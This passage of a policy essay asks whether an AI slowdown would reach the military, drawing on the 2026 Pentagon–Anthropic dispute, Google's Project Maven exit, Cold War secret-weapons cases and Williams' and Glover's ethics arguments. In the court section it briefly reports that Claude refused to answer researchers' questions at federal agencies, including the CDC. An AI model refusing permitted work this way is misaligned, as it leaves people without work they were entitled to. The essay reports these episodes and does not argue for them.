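Washington and Beijing have also started to talk about AI. According to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on 25 September, after Trump's summit with Xi, with the next exchange due by November. The incident channel could help the two militaries avoid misreading an accident as an attack, but as announced it doesn't limit either side's AI development.

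### How a civilian slowdown could reach the military

A military that buys its models from civilian companies will slow down if all of those companies do, even if no rule applies to the military. Suppose the suppliers normally release a major new model every six months but agree to release one a year. An army that installs each new model within days then gets one upgrade a year instead of two. It stays just as close to the public frontier, but the frontier moves more slowly.

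US policy makes this route more important. In a June memorandum, Trump told agencies to adapt commercial or open-source AI, and to develop their own only where a commercial product is unsuitable for security or mission reasons. He also told them to buy the most advanced models faster, to close the "capability gap" between the public and national security staff. By his account, the government is behind its civilian suppliers.

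The NSA's efforts to keep Mythos suggest that losing access to a single model can matter. A recently departed senior official compared giving it up entirely to "unilateral disarmament", according to Hindustan Times' *US AI arms race*, which draws on the New York Times. If the official is right, a slowdown by all the leading companies would hold the military back considerably, and the government would resist it for that reason.

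A pause in training new models would affect military AI less if some companies didn't join it. The Pentagon could switch to Nvidia's models or to another company's open-weight ones. A pause also wouldn't stop an army from getting more out of the models it already has by fine-tuning them on secret data, connecting them to more tools and training its staff better.

### Could the state simply override the companies?

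Defenders of the argument from secret military AI have a strong reply: a state that badly wants better AI doesn't have to wait for its suppliers. It can order them to continue or fund its own programme.

The United States has a law for the first option, the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president require companies to accept and prioritise contracts that he considers necessary for national defence. During the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the blogger thezvi wrote in *AI #158* that if there were "an actual national security need", the contract's wording would not stop the government. Liu Shaoshan, the third researcher in the Global Times report, said of Amodei's essay that once people describe AI as a technology that settles national security, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure", and governments don't usually leave that to its owners.

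Compulsion works best for models that already exist, since officials could demand a copy and run it. It is less certain that they could make a company build the next one, because no court has decided whether the Act lets a president order a company to train a more powerful model against its will. Researchers could also resign, and those who stayed might work badly. Trump's memorandum relies on a milder threat, which is that agencies are to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. That threat would not work against a general slowdown, because ending the contracts would deprive the military of the models it wanted. The memorandum already allows exceptions of up to a year where national security requires them.

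The same memorandum orders a plan for secure government computing facilities and a reserve of outside AI experts. These would help a government laboratory take over from the companies, but they do not yet make up for the government's shortage of chips and specialists.

The reply is therefore strongest against a slowdown that companies carry out alone and against the government's wishes. Such a slowdown might even lead officials to start the secret programme that they have so far had little reason to build. The reply is much weaker against a slowdown that the government supports, because the officials who would have to override the companies would themselves have agreed to it. Trump has so far refused to support one.

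## What happened when companies refused military work?

In 2018 Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, and in early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models without limits. Each time, other companies took over the work. These cases give some evidence of how armed forces respond when one company refuses, but they don't show what a general slowdown would do, because Google and Anthropic both kept developing AI.

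### Google and Project Maven

Google was one of several contractors on Project Maven, the drone-footage programme. Its share was small at first, reportedly $9 million to $15 million. After Gizmodo revealed the work in March 2018, thousands of employees signed a letter of protest and about a dozen resigned. On 1 June Diane Greene, then head of Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it ran out in March 2019.

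That gave the Pentagon nine months to find someone else. In March 2019 The Intercept reported that Kent Walker, a senior Google executive, had said in an internal email that another technology company would take over and run some of the work on Google's ordinary cloud service. Google therefore stopped writing the software but still expected to rent out some of the machines. The defence start-up Anduril had also begun working on Maven by then. In December 2019 Business Insider reported that Palantir had taken over Google's part.

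The public record doesn't show how much time Maven lost, if any. The programme had other contractors throughout, and it kept growing under Palantir. It might have grown faster with Google, but there is little sign of lasting damage. Many companies could also recognise vehicles in video by 2018, so Google was fairly easy to replace.

The protest had more effect on Google itself. A week after Greene's announcement, the company published AI principles promising not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. It kept the option of doing other military work, such as cybersecurity. That October it stopped bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it wasn't sure the work would fit the principles. Amazon and Microsoft said publicly that they would keep supplying the military.

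Google removed the weapons pledge in February 2025, less than seven years after making it. Two of its executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, justified the change by saying that democracies should lead AI development as global competition grows. Five months later Google took one of the Pentagon's frontier AI contracts, and in May 2026 DefenseScoop listed it among the eight companies with agreements for classified networks.

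### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic looked much harder to replace, because at the start of 2026 it was the only company with a frontier model on the Pentagon's classified networks. A rival couldn't quickly take its place, either. Anthropic had spent 18 months being vetted for its top-secret clearance, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

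In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic were discussing whether to put Claude on the unclassified platform GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic's terms for military users already permitted many uses, including offensive cyber operations. The company agreed to drop most of the remaining limits but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

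Amodei explained his reasons in emails to the Pentagon's Emil Michael. He didn't think Claude could carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". He offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The Pentagon objected to a company having any say over lawful operations. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Officials also worried that people could die if a model refused a request during an operation. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) makes a similar case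 on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thinks a supplier the military depends on creates uncertainty in operations if it reserves control over lawful uses.

If Parnell was right about what the Pentagon wanted, the two limits would have changed little in practice. They were also hard to enforce, because Anthropic had no technical means of stopping a forbidden use on the government's networks and couldn't directly see what officers did with the model.

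Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" but said he had many other vendors. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services without the limits. The court later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, since the first treats the company as a danger to national security and the second as essential.

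Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving some of them six months to phase it out, and Hegseth announced the designation, which he formalised under two laws on 3 March. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, so the Pentagon was using Claude in the war as it began to replace it.

### Two laws and two rulings

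Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, with opposite results. On 27 August, the federal court in California struck down the first designation. The law used to justify it concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage a system, and by then the government had conceded that Anthropic had no access to its models once they were running on national security systems. The judge found that officials had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, but she stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

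On 25 September the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation 2–1. The designation rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, might manipulate a system, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The majority concluded that Hegseth acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its advocacy.

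The majority relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The California court had considered a similar episode at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention much less serious. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The dissenting judge in Washington thought the 2018 law required malicious intent, which nobody had shown.

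On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably grant the rehearing, because it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. No decision had been reported by the start of December. The Pentagon could therefore keep Anthropic out of its contracts, while the California court's injunction blocked the broader ban.

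### How long the replacement took

The six-month phase-out should have ended in late August. In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On 10 September Michael told Vincent and other reporters that "about 90%" had moved. He said all the work on Palantir's Maven system had moved "months ago" and the rest would follow by the end of September.

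On 5 October, 220 days after Trump's order and more than five weeks past the original deadline, the Pentagon told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. But several people familiar with the matter told the BBC that staff were still using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran, and that Claude was embedded in Maven (*Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, MyJoyOnline's reprint of the BBC's report).

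This is hard to reconcile with Michael's account. Palantir might have moved Maven's main functions early while some teams kept using Claude through it, or one of the accounts might be wrong. Michael also didn't say what his 90% measured. It could have been 90% of systems, users or contracts, and the remaining 10% might have included the work that was hardest to move.

It took the Pentagon about seven months to replace one embedded model, Claude, when several rivals were willing to step in. Lauren Kahn, the former Pentagon official, told the BBC that the time it took showed that "these things are not just plug and play". But the seven months did not delay military AI, because the Pentagon went on using Claude until the replacements were ready. Google likewise worked on Maven until its contract ran out.

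A company that withdrew its model overnight would leave the military with a gap. But Anthropic couldn't switch off the copies of its model on classified networks, and Amodei had offered to help with the handover.

The Pentagon's costs from the switch are not public. Anthropic estimates its own lost business at billions of dollars, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, but the company has an interest in a high figure.

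### Whether the replacements were as good

Michael said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's models, and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, said in October that replacing Anthropic's AI had had no operational impact (Stan 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*).

Both men have a stake in that answer. Michael was negotiating with Anthropic before the ban and wrote the memorandum that justified it. Sankar's company sells Maven to the Pentagon and had built Claude into it (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*). Neither is known to have published test results. Even if users do prefer the new models, that may be partly because the models are more recent. Michael was talking about recent versions of ChatGPT and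 didn't say which version of Claude his users were comparing them with.

The BBC's sources were less positive. They said staff saw Claude as a critical tool for sorting through large amounts of information, and a former senior official recalled "concern" about moving to OpenAI and other tools. Several of these people were anonymous, and some were contractors, who may simply have disliked rebuilding their work. Together, the accounts suggest that the replacements were good enough for most of what officers did with Claude, but they don't rule out some loss.

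One of the BBC's sources said that Pentagon employees used Mythos, Anthropic's model with unusual hacking abilities, throughout the dispute, and the White House had let the NSA keep it. In August, the government was still discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos in several sensitive areas, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The Pentagon's statement of 5 October implies that its use of Mythos has ended too, but it isn't clear whether officials meant to include the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon.

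The contrast suggests, as a rough rule, that when one company refuses, a military loses at most the difference between that company's model and the best one it can still get. That difference was small for summarising reports, because several companies offered something similar. Officials evidently thought it was large for finding weaknesses in computer networks, and they made an exception to their own ban.

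### What happened to the limits

Anthropic kept its two limits and lost the customer. The refusal's effect on other companies' terms is harder to judge. OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within a day of Trump's order and said it also opposed mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. But its contract allowed "all lawful purposes" and barred the models from directing autonomous weapons only where law or Pentagon policy already required human control. The May agreements with eight companies used similar wording.

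The refusal arguably achieved something, because OpenAI might not have published any limits without the dispute. But the Pentagon may have accepted OpenAI's wording because it gave up very little by doing so.

What happened to Anthropic might also discourage other companies from setting any limits. Seventeen former national security officials told the D.C. Circuit in October that no company could keep a promise to develop AI safely "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* also describes a risk for other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants. These are predictions, and the officials were supporting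 Anthropic. No company is publicly known to have dropped a safeguard because of the ruling, though one that did would have little reason to announce it.

The punishment was also less severe than it first looked. In October Anthropic reached a new discount deal covering civilian federal agencies, where it says use of Claude has grown about twentyfold in a year, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*. In November it listed its shares on Nasdaq. A company with many other customers can evidently survive a break with the Pentagon, but a start-up that depends on defence contracts might not, and so would have more reason to give in.

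### Why a refusal by every company would be different

Both cases support the futility argument. When a company objected to the work, the Pentagon found another within months. The dispute with Anthropic is the stronger example, because the company was the only one of its kind on classified networks and the military was at war. A single company probably can't deny AI to the US military by refusing to sell it.

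The cases are much weaker evidence about what would happen if all the leading companies slowed down. The Pentagon could replace Claude because OpenAI, Google and xAI had spent billions of dollars on models of similar ability and were willing to supply them. Hegseth himself told Amodei that he had other vendors. If all of those companies had refused the same two uses, he would have had to choose between accepting the limits, compelling a company and relying on weaker models. Nobody knows which he would have chosen, though his threat to use the Defense Production Act suggests that he would at least have considered compulsion.

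AI development did not slow down. Anthropic's dispute was over two uses of models it had already trained, and it kept training stronger ones during the dispute. Google also continued its AI research after leaving Maven. The models available to the military therefore kept improving, which is partly why the replacements were as good as they were.

Who replaced the companies also matters for the argument from secret military AI. Palantir had taken over Google's part of Maven by the end of 2019, and in 2026 Anthropic's work went to OpenAI and its rivals. As far as the public record shows, no secret government laboratory took over the work either time. There may be no such laboratory, or buying may have been easier while some companies were still willing to sell. If buying was just easier, a government might still build its own models if no company would sell to it.

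## Did feared secret weapons programmes turn out to be real?

Governments often acted on fears of a rival's secret weapons before AI existed, and archives and former insiders have since shown what some of those rivals were doing. In five well-known cases, American fears were badly exaggerated about the German atomic bomb and Soviet missiles, but broadly right about the Soviet hydrogen bomb and Soviet nuclear testing. In the fifth case, the Soviet biological weapons programme was larger than almost anyone in the West had suspected.

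### The German atomic bomb

Refugee physicists such as Leo Szilard urged the United States to work on an atomic bomb because they feared Germany would get one first. The fear peaked in mid-1942, as the American project was moving from research to production. In June the physicist Arthur Compton warned that German atomic bombs might fall on the United States in 1943. Compton had no intelligence about the German work and assumed that German physicists knew what he knew. His warning also helped his case for speeding up his own project.

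He was right about what the Germans knew, but he misjudged what they would do with it. That same month, Hitler's armaments chief and his physicists estimated that a bomb would take three to four years, too long to affect the war, and Hitler decided against a crash programme (*Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022). The physicists carried on with a modest reactor project and thought they were well ahead of everyone else. The British were holding ten of them in a country house when the news of Hiroshima arrived, and it astounded them (Bernstein and Cassidy, *Bomb Apologetics*, 1995).

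The Allies learned gradually that Germany was not close to building an atomic bomb. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German project was not on course to produce one. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, agreed in January 1944 that a German bomb was unlikely, but he wouldn't treat the absence of evidence as conclusive. In November 1944 Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of a mission that searched captured laboratories, concluded that Germany had no bomb and no prospect of one soon. Groves doesn't seem to have been fully convinced until the spring of 1945.

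By then the fear of Germany was no longer driving the project. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, had joined to prevent a Nazi victory. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls Groves remarking at dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. When it became clear late that year that the Germans had given up on a bomb, Rotblat asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Some colleagues who shared his doubts stayed to see whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would save American lives in the war against Japan, or worried about their careers. Rotblat wrote this four decades later, but it is consistent with what officials said at the time. In June 1944 Secretary of War Henry Stimson was already describing the race with Germany to members of Congress in the past tense, and the work continued at full speed.

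The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article accepts that American scientists were right to start their bomb project in 1942, given how little they knew. But it argues that the project hastened the Soviet bomb by giving Soviet spies something to steal.

### The hydrogen bomb

After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, some American scientists and officials called for a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, a weapon hundreds of times more powerful. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons, asked its committee of scientific advisers, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, for advice.

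In its report of 30 October, the General Advisory Committee (1949) unanimously opposed an all-out effort to develop the hydrogen bomb, though it thought such an effort had a better than even chance of success within five years. Six of the eight members present wanted an unconditional American commitment not to build the bomb. The other two, Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it. They thought it highly probable that existing methods could detect a test by any country that broke the pledge.

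The six also answered the argument that the Russians might build the weapon anyway. They wrote that "our undertaking it will not prove a deterrent to them", that the United States could retaliate with its large stock of atomic bombs, and that the Russians might well fail to build it within a decade. On 31 January 1950 President Harry Truman announced that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue.

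The Soviet hydrogen bomb programme was real. *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* (Goncharov, 1996) traces it from Soviet documents. A small group of theorists began work in June 1946. In March 1948 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the Manhattan Project and spied for Moscow, handed over a detailed description of an American design. Soviet leaders took it as evidence that the Americans might be making major advances, and in June they ordered feasibility studies and set up a second group, which included Andrei Sakharov. *The Riddle of the Third Idea*, in Scientific American, also reports that they took the material as proof of an intensive American effort.

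The Americans had no such effort under way and were still doing mainly theoretical work. In 1950 their own calculations showed that the design would fail. The Soviet government had expanded its programme partly because it overestimated the American one, and Truman's announcement probably spurred it further. Lavrenti Beria, who oversaw the Soviet project, had put off new administrative decisions on the hydrogen bomb since a conference in June 1949. Less than four weeks after Truman spoke, the Soviet government ordered its scientists to build one.

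American restraint might have slowed this work, but Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that Stalin and Beria would have gone ahead regardless, and would have seen an American halt as a trick or a sign of weakness. This is strong testimony for the futility argument, although Sakharov was a junior scientist at the time and took no part in the leaders' decisions.

It is less clear that restraint would have endangered the United States. The Americans exploded a ten-megaton device in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a much smaller hydrogen weapon in August 1953 and one of the more powerful type in November 1955. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, considered what might have happened if Truman had taken the committee's advice. In his worst plausible case, the Americans start only after the Soviet test of 1953, take as long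 as they actually did, and explode their large device in April 1956, about five months behind the Soviet Union.

The United States would still have had powerful weapons during those five months. In November 1952 it also tested an atomic bomb of several hundred kilotons that needed no hydrogen fuel (Goncharov, 1997, *Milestones in the History of Hydrogen Bomb Construction in the Soviet Union*). But York's calculation assumes that Washington would have detected the Soviet test and reacted at once. The committee was also too optimistic in expecting the Russians to need more than ten years, since they needed about six.

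### The missile gap

In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles, which could reach the United States in about half an hour. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this fear by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. Newspapers credited the Soviets with hundreds of missile launchers when the United States had none, according to a US intelligence official's recollections in *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960* (1981). John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in the 1960 presidential election.

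American analysts knew that the Soviets were testing missiles but had little evidence of how many they had deployed. To estimate the likely total, one *National Intelligence Estimate*, which the State Department later published, calculated how many missiles the Soviets would theoretically need to cripple American bomber bases in a first salvo. This kind of calculation shows what a rival might want, which can be very different from what it has built. Anyone who infers a secret Chinese AGI project from the value that AGI would have for China is reasoning the same way.

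Spies, intercepted communications and photographs settled the question of whether the Soviet Union led in long-range missiles in late 1961, according to a historical essay by the CIA. That September, *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961), since published by the State Department, put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers. The Air Force's intelligence chief dissented in the same document. He thought about 50 was likely, and gave the Soviet Union's "aggressive foreign policy" as one of his reasons. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear adviser, later wrote that the Soviets had exactly four ICBMs against about 40 American ones. His number is below the declassified range, but the United States was ahead by either figure.

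The United States deployed 1,000 of its new Minuteman missiles, although the missile gap that had helped to justify the build-up didn't exist. The fear was less wrong about the future. A later estimate published by the State Department put the Soviet force at 205–235 launchers in mid-1964, and by October 1972 US intelligence counted more than 1,500.

Whether American racing caused the Soviet build-up is disputed. *Is There A (New) Strategic Arms Race?* (Trachtenberg, 2020) cites 1970s work by the strategist Albert Wohlstetter, who argued that the United States had not instigated the arms race. Wohlstetter also found that American officials had exaggerated the Soviet threat before 1961, then repeatedly underestimated Soviet missile deployments in the 1960s.

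### The nuclear test moratorium

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958, voluntarily and without inspections, while they negotiated a treaty. President Dwight Eisenhower wanted to halt tests, but his advisers had disagreed about it for years. According to the National Security Archive, Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, and senior Pentagon officials thought testing was necessary to stay ahead of the Soviets. Opponents also worried that during a halt the Soviets would test in secret or prepare to resume testing while the United States did neither.

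No good evidence has emerged that the Soviet Union carried out full-scale tests in secret during the moratorium, but it did prepare to resume testing. In July 1961 Khrushchev told his weapons scientists that tests would start again that autumn. When Sakharov objected, Khrushchev told him to leave politics to those who understood it. The Soviet government announced the decision on 30 August. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, US officials had learned through intelligence that the announcement was coming and had begun drafting a reply. The first explosion followed on 1 September. By early November the Soviets had carried out more than 50 tests, including one of about 50 megatons, the largest human-made explosion ever.

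American analysts thought the Soviets had several technical reasons for resuming nuclear tests. The State Department's *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61* (1961) lists missile defences, lighter warheads and more efficient use of nuclear material. The United States began underground tests within about two weeks but wasn't ready for a large series of atmospheric tests until April 1962. Kennedy concluded that the United States should never again offer a moratorium without inspections.

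In 1960 and 1961, American scientists at Los Alamos secretly carried out about 35 experiments in which nuclear material released a tiny amount of energy, to check whether weapons could explode by accident. The US government considered these compatible with the moratorium, but a suspicious Soviet official might have disagreed.

The moratorium prevented almost three years of tests by the three countries. It also gave the Soviets a head start of several months when it ended, but as far as the public record shows, this did not become a lasting military lead. In 1963 the three governments agreed to ban all tests except underground ones.

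A pause in training AI models could end in a similar way. If researchers kept improving their methods and collecting chips during the pause, whoever was better prepared to restart could make a sudden jump.

### Biopreparat

Biological weapons are the strongest historical case for the argument from secret military AI. In November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced them and limited American research to defence. His advisers considered germs slow and unreliable on the battlefield, and the United States could already deter attacks with nuclear weapons. Supporters of the decision also feared that American research would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. It banned countries from developing, producing or stockpiling these weapons, but it did not provide for routine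 inspections.

The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its own programme, which dated from the 1920s. In about 1973 it created Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made medicines and vaccines. Ken Alibek, its deputy head, defected to the United States in 1992. He said that Biopreparat employed more than 30,000 people and that about 60,000 worked on Soviet biological weapons in total. By his account, a plant in Stepnogorsk, Kazakhstan, could have produced 300 tonnes of anthrax in less than a year of war.

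The programme's existence and broad purpose are well established. Another defector, visits by Western inspectors and papers kept by a Communist Party official all support Alibek's account. Some of his technical claims are disputed, and other researchers can't confirm all of his numbers.

The programme stayed largely hidden for about 16 years. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States publicly raised its suspicions the following year, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found the explanation plausible. The turning point came in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Two years later the biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues showed that most of the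 Sverdlovsk victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of the laboratory.

Soviet officials appear to have believed, or at least told their staff, that the United States was cheating too. Alibek wrote that he believed this until December 1991, when he toured former American weapons sites and found them abandoned or converted to other uses. American intelligence may have encouraged the mistake. Raymond Garthoff, a former US diplomat, argued that the FBI had used a double agent to tell Moscow that the American programme was secretly continuing. A 1975 Senate investigation revealed that a CIA official had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin despite Nixon's order to destroy such stocks.

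These suspicions don't fully explain the Soviet decision. Soviet biologists had also told their leaders that genetic engineering could produce new weapons, which brought the biologists money and laboratories. The false American signals may have mattered less than the biologists' ambitions, or may have given officials an excuse.

### Did restraint leave the United States worse off?

Nixon's decision did not stop the Soviet programme, and it left the United States without biological weapons while its rival made them on a large scale. Americans were more vulnerable than they knew, because routine smallpox vaccination ended in 1972 and, according to Alibek, the Soviets later stockpiled tonnes of the virus.

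But American germ weapons probably wouldn't have helped. They wouldn't have protected anyone from infection, and the United States could already threaten nuclear retaliation. Better intelligence and larger stocks of vaccine would have reduced the danger more. An American programme might have taught defensive researchers something about the weapons they faced, though the convention allowed defensive research anyway. It would also have risked accidents and given Soviet officials a genuine reason to continue their own programme.

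The Soviet Union is not known to have used the weapons against the United States. This is some comfort, but it doesn't prove that restraint was safe, because the two countries never fought the kind of war the Soviets had prepared for.

| Case | What Americans feared | What the rival was doing | When the truth came out | What racing or restraint changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German atomic bomb | Germany would have a bomb first | A modest reactor project | Gradually, from late 1943 to spring 1945 | Racing produced the bomb sooner and helped Soviet spies |
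| Hydrogen bomb | The Soviets would build one | Theoretical work from 1946, expanded in 1948 | Tests in 1953 and 1955; details in the 1990s | Racing put the US first and probably sped up Soviet work |
| Missile gap | A large Soviet lead | A small force, with a large build-up later | Late 1961 | Racing helped to justify a large US force; its effect on the Soviets is disputed |
| Test moratorium | Secret tests or preparations | Preparing to resume; no known full-scale secret tests | August 1961 | Restraint stopped tests for almost three years, then gave the Soviets a short head start |
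| Biological weapons | Little fear of a programme this large | A vast programme in breach of a treaty | 1989 to 1992 | Restraint didn't stop the Soviets; no clear military harm to the US |

Most of the evidence about restraint comes from the only two of these cases in which the United States held back, the nuclear test moratorium and biological weapons. The Soviet Union took advantage both times, which supports the claim that unilateral or unverified restraint doesn't reliably stop a rival. Neither case is good evidence that restraint puts a country at a disadvantage, because the United States suffered no clear lasting harm. However, it had a large nuclear arsenal throughout, and a country without one might have fared worse.

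The level of fear was also a poor guide to a programme's size. Americans feared a German atomic bomb most in the month that Germany decided against a crash effort to build one, and they worried relatively little about Soviet biological weapons when Biopreparat was starting up.

### The missing cases

Five famous cases can't show how often feared secret programmes are real. Historians can compare fears with facts only where someone eventually found the facts, so programmes that stayed secret are missing. Anyone relying on the public record would either mistake those programmes for false alarms or never hear of them. Without Pasechnik and Alibek, Biopreparat might have looked like a false alarm for much longer.

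A list of secret programmes also leaves out the ones that nobody started. If a government decided against a weapon because its rival held back, the decision may have left only a few memos, or nothing. The list therefore makes restraint look less effective than it may have been. But exaggerated fears may be overrepresented, because a false alarm that led to an arms race makes a memorable story.

Other cases don't settle the question either. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found a larger Iraqi nuclear programme than they had expected. After the 2003 invasion, they found none of the weapons stockpiles that the American and British governments had cited as a reason for war.

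### How AI differs

The largest difference is that civilian companies lead in AI. In all five cases governments controlled the work, and there was no commercial market for hydrogen bombs or weaponised anthrax. Nixon could end American development of biological weapons by ordering his officials to stop. A president who wanted to slow AI would have to persuade or compel companies with customers, investors and competitors. But a slowdown by those companies could also affect their military customers, whereas a secret weapons laboratory in the 1970s didn't depend on civilian products in the same way.

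AI may also be easier to exaggerate than missiles. Missy Cummings, an AI researcher cited in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article, argues that a country could fake advances in AI fairly easily and lead others to spend heavily on copying abilities that might not be achievable. Khrushchev's boasts had a similar effect, and photographs eventually exposed them, but a photograph of a data centre doesn't show how capable its models are.

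Military leaders would also find AI harder to give up than biological weapons, which Nixon's advisers thought had little use. AI can help with intelligence, logistics and hacking, and nuclear retaliation isn't a credible response to most of what an enemy could do with it. The lack of obvious harm after 1969 is therefore weak reassurance about military AI as a whole.

The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk is relevant to the danger that people lose control of AI. The leak killed Soviet citizens, and an American stock of anthrax would not have protected them. Similarly, if the danger is that a laboratory loses control of its own system, a second laboratory racing to build the same thing adds another chance of an accident. Defenders of racing can reply that a more capable AI might help contain someone else's, whereas a stock of anthrax could not help contain a leak.

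## Does "someone else will build it" justify building it?

Some of the feared rivals in these cases did build the weapon, and might have done so whatever the United States decided. That doesn't settle whether an American scientist, or his government, was right to build it too. Philosophers have argued about the excuse that someone else will build it since the 1970s, often with examples from weapons research.

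### George and the keener chemist

The best-known example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in "A Critique of Utilitarianism", his part of a 1973 book with J. J. C. Smart. In the example, George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, and his wife has to work, which puts a strain on their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that the job would go to someone without his scruples, who would probably push the research harder.

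Consequentialists judge an act only by its results. Utilitarians, who measure results by people's well-being, would tell George to take the job, because his family would be better off and the research would go more slowly. Williams doubted this answer. He objected that utilitarians leave no room for the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, more than for what other people do. If George refuses and the keener chemist develops a weapon, a utilitarian counts that weapon against George's decision. Williams also thought that George would lose his integrity if he had to treat his deepest commitments as one more item in a calculation.

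People who worry about complicity reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. They hold that anyone who joins a project shares responsibility for it, even if it would have gone ahead anyway. When George turns the job down, the head of the laboratory, not George, decides to hire the other chemist, who decides to accept.

George's position resembles that of an AI company that believes it is more careful than its rivals. But Williams thought that George was too obscure to influence anyone by his example, and that other chemists had probably already made up their minds. A leading AI company can't assume its example has no influence, because its competitors, its staff and several governments watch what it does.

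### Glover's answer

The philosopher Jonathan Glover defended a consequentialist view in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975; Polish translation, Glover, 2003). He considered a scientist who admits that his country would do better not to research chemical weapons, but who says, correctly, that someone else will do the work if he doesn't. Glover noted that a hired killer could say the same. Most people wouldn't take the excuse seriously from a killer, but anyone who judges acts by their results will find it hard to refute.

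Glover replied that the scientist has probably overlooked some of the consequences of his choice. If he refuses, he can look for more useful research, which the other applicants might not have done. His refusal may also make weapons work a little less respectable among his colleagues. If he takes the job and secretly works as slowly as he can, he has to lie for years, and the dishonesty may spread to the rest of his life.

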